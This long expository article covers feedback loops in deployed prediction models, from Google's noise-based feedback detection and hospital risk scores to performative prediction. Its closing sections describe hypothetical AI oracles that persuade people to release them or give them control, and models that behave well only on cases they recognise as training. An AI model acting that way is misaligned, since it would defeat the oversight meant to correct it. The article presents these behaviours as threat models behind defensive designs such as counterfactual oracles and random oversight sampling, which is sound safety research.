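Sometimes an operator cannot withhold an output, because many programs depend on the model's predictions and it may be unclear what they should do if one is missing. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed an alternative for Google's systems. The operator publishes every prediction with a little random noise added, then checks whether the noise affects the model's later predictions.

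*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager, 2015) gives an example from advertising. One team's model estimates whether a search query has commercial intent, partly from how much advertisers pay per click. Another team starts using these estimates to decide how many ads to consider for each query. More ads mean more competition and a higher price per click, which in turn raises the model's estimate of commercial intent. The first team may not know that the second is using its estimates.

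In the simplest version of the method, publishing a prediction y today shifts tomorrow's prediction by βy. The team publishes ŷₜ + ν instead of ŷₜ, where ν is the noise, and estimates

β̂ = Cov(ŷₜ₊₁, ν) / Var(ν).

The noise comes from a random number generator, so it can be related to tomorrow's prediction only if the published prediction affected the model's later inputs. The test doesn't require knowing how that happened. The standard error of β̂ is about σ/(σᵥ√n), where σ is the standard deviation of tomorrow's predictions and σᵥ is that of the noise. With σ = 1, σᵥ = 0.1 and 100,000 predictions, it is about 0.03, which is enough to detect a β of 0.1. Subtracting the part of tomorrow's prediction that today's explains makes the estimate more precise.

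More noise makes feedback easier to detect but makes the published predictions worse. Chamandy and colleagues simulated a year of weekly predictions, estimating the feedback each week and subtracting it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.7 worked well. With 0.1, the corrections were erratic. With 1.3, the early predictions were poor and the later ones were not much steadier.

The evidence for the method is limited. Wager and colleagues tested it in a pilot study with a real Google model, but not in a live experiment. They added artificial feedback to half of about 100,000 historical records, using rules they had devised. The method recovered the approximate shape of this feedback, even though the rules broke its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction.

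Adding noise also cannot detect an effect that raises every prediction by the same amount, because it only shows how feedback changes as the prediction changes. A team that uses it to estimate what would happen with no published predictions has to extrapolate from small changes to the predictions. The method is therefore better suited to detecting contamination than to measuring the outcome that predictions have not influenced.

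### Actions the system never takes

Reweighting cannot correct for an action with a propensity of zero. If Stripe blocked every payment with a score above 90, its log would contain no outcomes for such payments, so there would be nothing to reweight. Stripe would have to guess those outcomes from payments with lower scores.

Bottou and colleagues bound how much the missing part could change the estimate. They discard cases whose weights exceed a cap and report two sources of uncertainty separately. One is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the log grows. The other comes from situations that the old rule rarely or never explored. If the outcome lies between 0 and M, and the new rule would be in those situations a fraction u of the time, those situations could add anything from 0 to Mu to the average. With a yes-or-no outcome and u = 10%, that is ten percentage points of uncertainty.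 Reducing it requires changing the lottery or finding a better variable for the weights, because more data from the same lottery will not help.

In the Bing experiment, people saw the arrangement of ads but not the scores that determined it. Bottou and colleagues therefore compared the probability of each arrangement under the old and new rules, instead of the probability of each score. Many different scores lead to the same arrangement, so the probabilities under the two rules overlapped much more, and the same data gave accurate estimates for a wider range of reserves.

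Overlap is a severe problem for long text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a new model is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token in a 500-token answer. The weight of that answer is then 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰. Almost any particular answer has a propensity so small that it is effectively zero.

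Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how much this matters using five versions of a language-model system and 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They took GPT-5's ratings as the true quality. Self-normalised weighting picked the better of two versions only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. Generating new answers and scoring them with a cheaper AI judge, calibrated against a small number of GPT-5 ratings, picked the better version 94% of the time.

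Reducing the largest weights made the weights much more even but raised the accuracy only to 47%, though Landesberg and Narayan had expected it to fix the problem. The old version had seldom written the kind of answer the new one typically would, and no adjustment of the weights could change that. A doubly robust estimate did no better than the calibrated judge alone. They think logged data may still be good enough for short outputs, near-copies of the old model, and choices such as which tool to use.

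The problem is at least as bad for agents, which take many steps in a row. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights in tasks such as online shopping spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The rankings from plain weighting had an average correlation of −0.61 with the agents' real performance, so they tended to be backwards. Rankings from a simulator that the researchers trained on the logs had a correlation of +0.82. Most of the comparisons were between only five variants of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random, so it is unclear how well the simulator would rank agents that differ in subtler ways.

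*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) matches answers by meaning instead of exact wording, much as Bottou and colleagues matched arrangements of ads instead of scores. It turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and gives human-rated logged answers more weight if they are close to the new model's answers. The weighted ratings then correct the scores from a panel of small AI judges. In estimates of how often people would prefer GPT-4's answers to other models', the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 41 for plain weighting and 9 for the doubly robust method. The method works only if the judges make similar errors on answers with similar meanings and the new model's answers resemble some of the logged ones. The zero-propensity limit therefore still applies, but to meanings instead of exact wording.

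An operator can also avoid the problem by randomising something simpler than text. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, consider a service whose users choose between several language models. Its ordinary logs are misleading because someone who likes concise answers may both choose a concise model and rate it highly. Jin and Syrgkanis propose a small experiment that picks the model at random. The ratings from this experiment show how people value different answers to a given prompt, and rerunning each model on stored prompts shows which answers it would give. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these ratings and the reruns together determine how well each model would do on average. The ordinary logs can then make the estimate more precise, but they can't replace the experiment. The proof holds for single answers but fails for longer conversations, in which the user's earlier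 reactions affect what the model writes next.

An operator who wants outcomes free of the AI's influence can often, in practice, randomise only whether to show or withhold each output. If the system withholds 5% of its answers at random, no weight exceeds 20, however long the answers are. The outcome of a withheld case doesn't depend on what the hidden answer said, so an analyst can use it to score the predictions of any later model, even one that writes nothing like the old one. This method suits forecasts and warnings, where the event eventually happens or doesn't. It is much less useful for essays or advice, because if nobody reads them there may be no outcome to compare them with.

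## The case for recovering the missing outcomes without withholding

Holdouts and randomised decisions can both do harm, because some patients go without a useful warning, or a payment company knowingly lets some fraud through. An operator might avoid this by estimating how much the AI's output changed the outcomes and subtracting that effect, by relying on evidence from before launch, which the AI has not influenced, or by deciding that the outcomes with the model in use are the ones worth predicting.

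### Subtracting the model's effect

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object to random withholding on ethical grounds and propose a calculation instead. A hospital model might raise an alert when it predicts a dangerous event. The alert makes doctors more likely to give a treatment that reduces the risk of the event. The hospital can count treatments before and after the model's launch. It can also estimate, without using the model, how well the treatment works.

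Let CE(I) be the treatment's average effect on the probability of the event among the patients who receive it, and let P(I) be the share of patients who receive it. The model's effect on the overall event rate is then

CE(M) = CE(I)_after × P(I)_after − CE(I)_before × P(I)_before.

Ansari and colleagues derive this by grouping patients according to whether they would get the treatment with the model and whether they would get it without the model. The model makes no difference to patients whose treatment would be the same either way. Patients who gain the treatment because of the model contribute the treatment's effect to the sum, and patients who lose it contribute the negative of that effect. Nobody can tell which patient belongs to which group, but the unobservable terms cancel in the sum, leaving only the totals before and after launch.

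The event rate without the model is the observed rate P(D) minus CE(M). If the model affects patients only through its alerts, the whole change took place among patients with an alert. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the same thing as precision, is therefore

PPV = P(D | alert) − CE(M) / P(alert),

and the sensitivity, or recall, is

sensitivity = 1 − P(D and no alert) / [P(D) − CE(M)].

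Suppose the model raises alerts for 2,000 of 10,000 patients. Without the model, 600 of those 2,000 patients would have the event, as would 200 of the other 8,000, so the true PPV is 30% and the true sensitivity is 75%. After launch, the share of patients who get the treatment rises from 5% to 15%, and the treatment lowers a patient's risk by 20 percentage points. CE(M) is then −0.2 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.02, or 200 prevented events. The hospital therefore records only 400 events among the 2,000 patients with alerts, for a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%. The formulas recover the true values, with 0.20 + 0.02/0.20 = 30% for PPV and 1 − 0.02/(0.06 + 0.02) = 75% for sensitivity.

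Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients under the care of 100 simulated doctors. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the observed PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios they tried, including one in which a new laboratory test and the model both prompted extra treatment at the same time.

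This is good evidence that the algebra is right. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in a hospital, because the simulated doctors did not use information that only they could see, even though it affected patients' risk. Real doctors routinely act on such information, which makes treatment effects hard to estimate from records.

The method depends on several assumptions, and the hospital's data can't confirm the most important ones:

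- The estimate of the treatment's effect accounts for everything that influences both who gets the treatment and who has the event.
- The model changes outcomes only by changing who gets that treatment.
- It does this only through alerts. A doctor who feels reassured by the absence of an alert, and treats the patient less, breaks this assumption.
- The treatment works as well after launch as it did when someone estimated its effect. Ansari and colleagues think ordinary monitoring can check this one.

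The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

Ansari and colleagues calculate how an error in the first assumption affects the corrected PPV. If the estimated treatment effect is wrong by b both before and after launch, the corrected PPV is wrong by b times the rise in the treatment rate, divided by the share of patients with an alert. In the example, if doctors gave the treatment mainly to sicker patients, it might seem to lower risk by only 10 points instead of 20. The corrected PPV would then be 25%, halfway between the observed figure and the true one.

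By the same formula, the error is close to zero when the model can't raise the treatment rate, as in an intensive care unit that is always full, but only if b stays the same. A model in a full unit is meant to change which patients get the beds. If doctors used to choose patients by their own judgement and now follow the score, the hidden differences between treated and untreated patients have probably changed too.

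Another limitation is that the formula compares today with the period before launch, not with what would happen today without the model. Suppose a new guideline would by now have raised the treatment rate from 5% to 10% even without the model. The formula would still give an event rate of 8%, but a holdout drawn today would have a rate of 7%, because the doctors of the held-out patients would follow the guideline too. When something other than the model has changed treatment, Ansari and colleagues also take the event rate among patients without alerts from records that predate the launch. They say that hospitals change too much for the overall event rate to stay constant, and it is hard to see why the rate in this group would stay constant either.

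### Watching untreated patients for changes

An operator may only need to detect when a model has started to go wrong, which is easier than measuring its performance. Records of untreated patients can be enough for this, though they are a poor substitute for a holdout for refitting the model.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, track how often untreated patients with a given score have the event. They use a form of CUSUM, a method from factory quality control that adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total crosses a limit. The procedure is valid if either of two assumptions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same score and recorded features, treatment decisions are unrelated to the patient's risk. The second is that doctors may use private information, but the distortion this causes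 stays constant over time.

For example, suppose that patients with a score of 30% have a 30% risk without treatment, but doctors spot and treat the sicker ones, so only 24% of the untreated patients have the event. If the rate among untreated patients later rises to 34% and the gap is still six points, the risk without treatment for all patients with that score has risen to 40%. The hospital underestimates the risk by six points both times but measures the ten-point rise correctly.

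The gap is unlikely to stay constant if doctors' trust in the model is changing. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system whose users responded to alerts differently depending on their earlier experience with it. Trust also reduces the amount of data, because if doctors treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain whose outcomes could reveal a problem. Simulations in the paper examine how too much trust can delay the alarm. On real records, the procedure did detect a change in a calculator for nausea and vomiting after surgery, raising an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a version that nobody had updated. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

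*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023), another paper from an overlapping group, compares six ways to monitor a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can respond to a prediction by booking a follow-up appointment. The hospital could check the model's average predictive values, check them separately for predefined groups of patients, or check that its predictions aren't overconfident for any group at all. The last check is the strictest and most sensitive, but its alarms are harder to interpret because a tiny group may have caused them. Each of these three checks can use either ordinary records or data from patients whom the hospital assigned to follow-up at random. Random assignment removes the need to guess at doctors' reasons, but it is a bigger intervention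 than hiding a score because it overrides the doctor's decision about care.

The two research groups reach different conclusions about the negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay free of the event, because they measure against different outcomes. Feng and colleagues want to know what would happen with no follow-up at all. They say the observed value is too high, because doctors book follow-up for some patients without an alert. Ansari and colleagues want to know what would happen under ordinary care without the model. Those patients would get the same follow-up then, so they say the model doesn't affect the value. A holdout measures the outcome that Ansari and colleagues use.

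### Silent running before launch

*Silent running* means running a model on live cases and recording its output without showing it to anyone. Before launch, this gives the operator outcomes the model has not influenced for every case, and no patient loses anything because the doctors have never had the output. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on medical AI, recommends silent running and off-policy evaluation as steps before expensive randomised trials.

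Great Ormond Street Hospital for Children in London ran a model silently for the first six months of 2024. The model used data from a child's first day in hospital to predict whether the stay would last more than three days (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026, *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*). It was right 88% of the time on a test set of past patients, but only 78% of the time on 1,052 live admissions. Nobody treating the children saw the predictions, so the model cannot have caused this drop. The children, the hospital's practices or the live data must have differed from the test set. If staff had been using the predictions, the hospital could not have ruled out contamination as the explanation.

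Many silent trials collect less evidence than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all the trials reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site.

Even a thorough silent trial can't show how people will respond to the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that such a trial can test a tool's accuracy, speed and reliability on incoming cases, but not whether the tool saves pathologists time.

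The evidence also goes out of date, because the untouched risk keeps changing after launch. Even the definition of the outcome may change. *The silent trial* describes a model that looks for obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images, where the correct answer was defined as whether the patient later had surgery. That depends on surgeons' judgement and on guidelines, which both change over time.

Once doctors see the output for every patient, the hospital can't repeat the silent run. It can run the next version silently while doctors use the current one, but the current version will have influenced the outcomes. To get outcomes that neither version has influenced, the hospital has to hide the current output for some patients. It could switch the model off for everyone for a month, but that month might be unusual, and doctors would have no warnings. It could instead hide the output for a random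 few per cent of patients, which would continue the silent run after launch.

### Taking the outcome under the model as the target

The most radical alternative is to stop trying to recover outcomes the model has not influenced. A hospital that intends to keep its model will never again treat patients without it, so perhaps it should predict what will happen with the model in place. This is clearly right for some purposes, such as deciding how many beds to staff next month. A manager making that decision needs to know how many patients will come back once the warnings and follow-up appointments have had their effect.

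The theory of performative prediction offers two versions of this target. Write L(θ, φ) for the average error of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. A model θ is *performatively stable* if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ) for every alternative θ′,

so that no other model would do better on the data that θ produces. It is *performatively optimal* if

L(θ, θ) ≤ L(θ′, θ′) for every alternative θ′,

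which means comparing each model on the data that it would itself produce. Retraining can find a stable model, because it needs only current data. Finding an optimal one requires knowing how people would respond to models that the operator has never deployed.

Stability used to be hard to guarantee. The older proofs required people to respond weakly and smoothly to predictions, but many institutions act on a cutoff. If a school gives extra help to every pupil whose predicted chance of graduating is below 60%, a tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a pupil gets help. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once people respond strongly enough, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem for which computer scientists don't expect any efficient method.

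Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, showed that an operator can avoid this problem by choosing at random among several models. They prove that a random mixture is approximately stable if the models come from any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average error ends up close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They assume nothing about how people respond. In the earlier example of a self-defeating outcome, ordinary retraining never settles because the outcome always lands on the opposite side of one half from the prediction. Refitting to the average of all outcomes so far gives predictions that settle close to one half, sometimes just above it and sometimes at or just below it, and the mixture of those predictions is nearly stable.

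This may take many deployments, and a company might release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, reduces the number to roughly d log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters in the model and ε is how far from perfect stability the operator will tolerate. It also proves that no method can do much better in the worst case when ε is small. Ignoring constants, a risk score with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001 would need about 70 deployments. That is feasible for a website, but a hospital that updates its score once a year would need decades.

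But reaching stability may not be worth the effort. Perdomo gives an example in which the probability of an event is always one percentage point closer to one half than the prediction. Predictions near 50% are then almost perfectly calibrated and stable, but their squared error is about 0.25, the worst any predictor could have. Always predicting 0 would make the event happen 1% of the time, with a squared error of 0.01.

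In medicine, a stable score can also mislead the doctor who uses it. The patient in the earlier example has a 50% risk untreated and a 10% risk treated, and the score settles at 30%. In this example, doctors treat at half strength when the score is 30%, and in proportion for other scores. If they saw the true untreated risk of 50%, they would treat at five-sixths strength, and the patient's risk would fall to about 17%. The patient would be much better off, even though the score of 50% would look badly wrong in the hospital's records.

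A defender of this approach could reply that the hospital should minimise harm to patients instead of prediction error. The theory allows this, since L can measure any kind of loss. But the hospital would then need experiments, or causal assumptions like those of Ansari and colleagues, to learn how patients would fare under other models.

Strong effects also make it harder to generalise from the people a model has already affected. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove worst-case limits on how much worse a model can do in a whole population than in the sample it learned from, when people in either may react to it. They apply these limits to German employment records, imagining an agency that offers training to job seekers with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment. The limits loosen as the agency sends more people on courses because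 of the predictions, though the actual error may be smaller than the limits allow.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem for all of these alternatives. It shows that deploying a model can harm patients while the model's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients stays the same or improves.

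Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare patients needless side effects, so it decides to treat only those who a model predicts will live longest. The prediction is of six-month survival and is based on how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

As an invented example, suppose a hospital used to give radiotherapy to all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survived six months, and the same 60 would have survived without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survived, but only 20 would have survived untreated. The model correctly predicts survival rates of 60% and 40%. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted chance of survival is above 50%, so patients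 with fast-growing tumours get no radiotherapy, and 20 more in every 100 die. Because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, tumour growth predicts survival better, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

Calibration gives some warning here, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients who now survive only 20% of the time. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after launch, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom the change made no difference. Poor calibration after launch is therefore a sign that the model has changed outcomes, for better or worse.

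The change in AUC is just as ambiguous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same:

| Whom the hospital treats under the model | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| patients likely to do well | everyone | harm | benefit |
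| patients likely to do well | no one | benefit | harm |
| patients at high risk | everyone | benefit | harm |
| patients at high risk | no one | harm | benefit |

They propose this as a way to look for past harm and don't recommend it for evaluating new models. In their numerical experiments, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in AUC without any extreme treatment effects.

In the radiotherapy example, silent running would have shown the model to be perfectly calibrated and given no sign of danger. Trying to predict outcomes as they occur with the model in use is worse. If the hospital refits the model to those outcomes, the new model will predict 20% for fast-growing tumours, and the same patients will go untreated. The refitted model is calibrated and performatively stable. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 when everyone was treated, so choosing the most accurate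 model would also favour the harmful policy.

Ansari and colleagues' method could in principle detect the harm. Radiotherapy used to prevent 20 deaths among 200 patients and now prevents none, so CE(M) is a ten-percentage-point increase in the death rate. But the hospital would need to know that the treatment works only on fast-growing tumours, and it can't learn this from its records, which contain no untreated patients from before launch. If the hospital used the average effect for everyone, it would detect only half of the harm.

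Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that the best test is a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen caregivers, withholds it from the others, and compares how their patients fare. The comparison is essential. If the hospital instead just refitted its model to patients whose doctors had no access to it, the prediction for fast-growing tumours would return to 40%, which is still below the cutoff, so those patients would still get no radiotherapy.

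### Testing whether predictions affect outcomes at all

None of this matters if people ignore the predictions or can't do anything about the outcome. A weather forecast doesn't change the weather, so a forecaster can check it against what happens. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) propose a test called OP-AB for finding out, before anyone trains a model, whether predictions would affect outcomes in a given setting.

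For each case, the operator tosses a fair coin and issues a prediction of 0 or 1 based on the result, ignoring everything known about the case. Once the outcomes are known, the operator compares the two groups with a chi-squared test, a standard check for whether two rates differ by more than chance. The coin is needed because a competent forecaster gives positive and negative predictions to different kinds of people, whose outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

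A significance threshold of 0.05 keeps false alarms to about 5%. If the event happens at rate α₀ after a prediction of 0 and at rate α₁ after a prediction of 1, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

N is about 190 for rates of 50% and 60%, and about 19,200 for rates of 50% and 51%. They use the term *region of indistinguishability* for effects too small to detect with the cases available. The formula is optimistic because it gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches significance. Actual results vary around the expected one, so a test of this size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take roughly twice as many cases.

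Most of the experiments use artificial effects, either in pure simulations or added to standard datasets, such as ones on diabetes and loans. In these experiments, the test easily finds large effects but rarely finds small ones. The one real case uses data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. They found that position affected clicks in the men's data (p = 0.014) but found no effect in the women's (p = 0.87).

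The effect for men was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. In samples from the women's data, the test gave a positive result at most 4.2% of the time, which Gower-Winter and Krempl take as its false alarm rate. But they have no independent evidence that position made no difference to women. The position of an item on a page is also rather different from a prediction that someone reads and acts on.

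OP-AB can show that predictions affect outcomes, but it can't rule it out. If a positive prediction raises the event rate by ten points for half the population and lowers it by ten points for the other half, the overall rate doesn't change and the test detects no effect, however many cases it includes. OP-AB can also be a harsher experiment than withholding, which it might make unnecessary. When a score is withheld, a doctor relies on her own judgement, whereas OP-AB would give her a prediction chosen by coin toss.

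## The case for training an adviser only on answers nobody read

Unlike a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a far more capable AI that answers open questions and can foresee how people will react might be able to plan what they do with its answers. If its developers reward it whenever an answer comes true, the highest rewards may go to answers that make themselves come true or that persuade someone to give the AI more control. Withholding answers can remove this incentive if the developers reward only answers that nobody has read, because the AI then gains no reward by influencing readers.

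### How the counterfactual oracle works

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turned this idea into a design called the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle here is an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. (It has no connection with the hypothetical operator of the same name in the comparison of holdout strategies.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's abilities. It can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and release would bring the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward would give that answer. Nobody knows how persuasive a future AI could be, and Armstrong and O'Rourke reason that a design safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

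The operator could shut the oracle down before anyone read the answer. The oracle would then gain nothing from persuading people, but it would gain nothing from being right either. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this with *erasure*, a random event that hides an answer from people and uses it only for scoring. Each question begins a new episode:

1. The oracle gives an answer, o, about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months.
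2. In most episodes there is no erasure. The operator shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and people read the answer only after that.
3. With a small probability, the erasure E happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and gives the oracle a score S(F, o).

The reward is therefore

R = I_E S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The answer that would talk people into releasing the oracle earns nothing when people read it, because the episode is already over. When the erasure happens, there is nobody to persuade. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the scoring system and is concerned only with the reward in the current episode, and both assumptions are contested for very capable systems.

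### Why the best answer is the untouched outcome

The score has to be a *proper scoring rule*, meaning one whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The best-known example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². More generally, any smooth, strictly convex function g gives a proper rule,

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o).

Choosing g(o) = o² gives the negative squared error plus F², a term that the oracle can't affect in an erased episode.

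The expected reward for an answer o is

E[R | o] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E, o].

Nobody reads o when the erasure happens, so o has no effect on F in those episodes. Write m for E(F | E), the expected value of F when nobody reads the answer. The expected score after an erasure is then

g(o) + (m − o)g′(o).

This is the height, at the point m, of the line that touches the curve g at o. A strictly convex curve lies above all its tangents except where they touch it, so the height is greatest when o = m. The answer that earns the most is therefore

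o = E(F | E).

If F is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, this is the probability that the event happens when nobody reads the answer, which is what the doctor deciding about aspirin wanted to know. P(E) scales every answer's expected reward equally, so the best answer is the same whether the operator erases 1% of answers or 50%. A lower rate slows learning, however, because the oracle gets feedback only from episodes in which its answer is erased.

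The operator can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores. With a suitable g, the oracle can also choose which value of a quantity to give a probability for, and it scores best by choosing the most likely one. But the automated system must be able to check the oracle's answer to every question without anyone having read it. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. The operator also should not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, since people would then read that oracle's answer instead.

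### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the design with a simulation of 26 fictional companies whose untouched profits are 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Investors and customers react to published predictions. If a company's untouched profit is c and the oracle publishes a prediction o, the profit becomes

0.7c + 0.6o.

For the company with c = 6, a counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6, which is exactly right whenever nobody sees the answer. When the oracle publishes this prediction, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

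An oracle trained on published predictions would raise its next answer to 7.8, which would push the profit up to 8.88. If it then predicted 8.88, the profit would rise to 9.53. The prediction and the profit would both settle at 10.5, where the prediction comes true because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. For any company, they would settle at 1.75c.

The oracle in the simulation was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and its only input was the company in question. It learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not on published answers. More training would not help, because if a company's profit would be c when nobody reads the answer, the correct counterfactual answer is c, and publishing it leads to a profit of 1.3c, an error of 0.3c. The average of c² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the mean squared error on published answers is 0.09 × 212.5,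 or about 19.

By contrast, the oracle that settles at 1.75c is always right when its answers are published, but its mean squared error on the untouched profits is about 120. An operator who compared the two oracles only on answers people had read would pick this one.

The simulation shows that a network can learn from erased episodes alone. It can't show that the design would restrain a manipulative AI, because the network had no means of persuading anyone and the formula for investors' reactions was fixed. The case for using the design with powerful advisers therefore depends on the derivation and its assumptions.

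### When several answers would come true

Each company has only one self-fulfilling prediction, but *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with three. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors also see the answer, which affects how hard everyone works and how much money comes in. With no answer, the chance of success is 40%. Announcing 10% makes the chance 10%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. An answer of 80% would also come true, but only precariously.

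If the oracle's reward depends on the accuracy of answers people read, its choice of forecast helps decide whether the founder's company succeeds. It might not even choose a self-fulfilling forecast. With the reaction curve that Heitzig uses, a forecast of certain failure leaves the company a 5% chance of success, and a forecast of certain success raises that chance to 95%. Both have an expected squared error of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the self-fulfilling forecasts of 10% and 90%. The two best-scoring forecasts are therefore both exaggerations, and they score equally well even though one makes the company very likely to fail and the other makes it very likely to succeed.

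This happens beyond the example too. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a prediction affects the outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen. In their simulations, the error was often more than 5 to 10%. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the highest-scoring report as close as they like to a self-fulfilling one, if the prediction's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes.

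Other researchers try to keep scoring the answers that people read, but score them differently. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, finds a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors. With these methods, the operator would not have to hide answers. The advantage of erasure is that it works for any number of outcomes and doesn't require knowing how people react.

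A counterfactual oracle would tell the founder 40%. It has no choice of answer, because E(F | E) is a single number. Heitzig objects that 40% is her chance of success if she doesn't read the answer, when she always intended to read it. Once she has, her chance falls to about 31%. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range instead, using a rule fixed in advance so that it still has no choice. In one version, the range would run from 10%, the self-fulfilling answer she would reach by asking repeatedly, to 40%, her chance with no answer.

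The objection is strong if the founder only wants to know what will happen, but much weaker if she is asking for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to prove false, because they hope to prevent the harm. An oracle rewarded when its published warnings came true would lose reward whenever somebody heeded one.

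### Making the draw after the decision

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar design while working on the different problem of how a person could supervise a machine that makes decisions too quickly or too often to check. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever it needs human feedback, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. On heads, it consults a person, who can take minutes or hours to reply. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions a day would consult someone about ten times a day.

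Christiano argues for keeping the probability of consulting the person above zero because the consultations give the system examples from which to learn to predict the person's judgement, and because they keep the person in practice. One person could oversee thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day.

In ordinary machine learning, developers label some data, train a model on it and then deploy the model. The world may change after that, or the model may have learned a pattern that held only in the training data. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes that developers keep labelling a random sample of live cases and training on them, which he calls *counterfactual oversight*. Any case can become a training case, and the sample is drawn after the model has made its decision.

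The timing matters because a model that could tell training cases from the rest might behave well only in training. If the draw comes later and the model can't predict it, nothing about a case reveals whether it will be in the sample. For any kind of bad decision,

P(bad | in the sample) = P(bad | not in the sample).

If 1% of a model's decisions are bad, a random sample of 500 has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of containing none of them. The model can't improve these odds by behaving well only on the sampled decisions, because it doesn't know which ones they are when it makes them. But a sample of 500 would probably miss a disaster that happens once in a million decisions. Christiano thinks most present systems don't need the full procedure, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to choose the sample. He values the procedure as a robust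 solution that takes fairly little effort and is worth keeping in mind when thinking about extreme cases.

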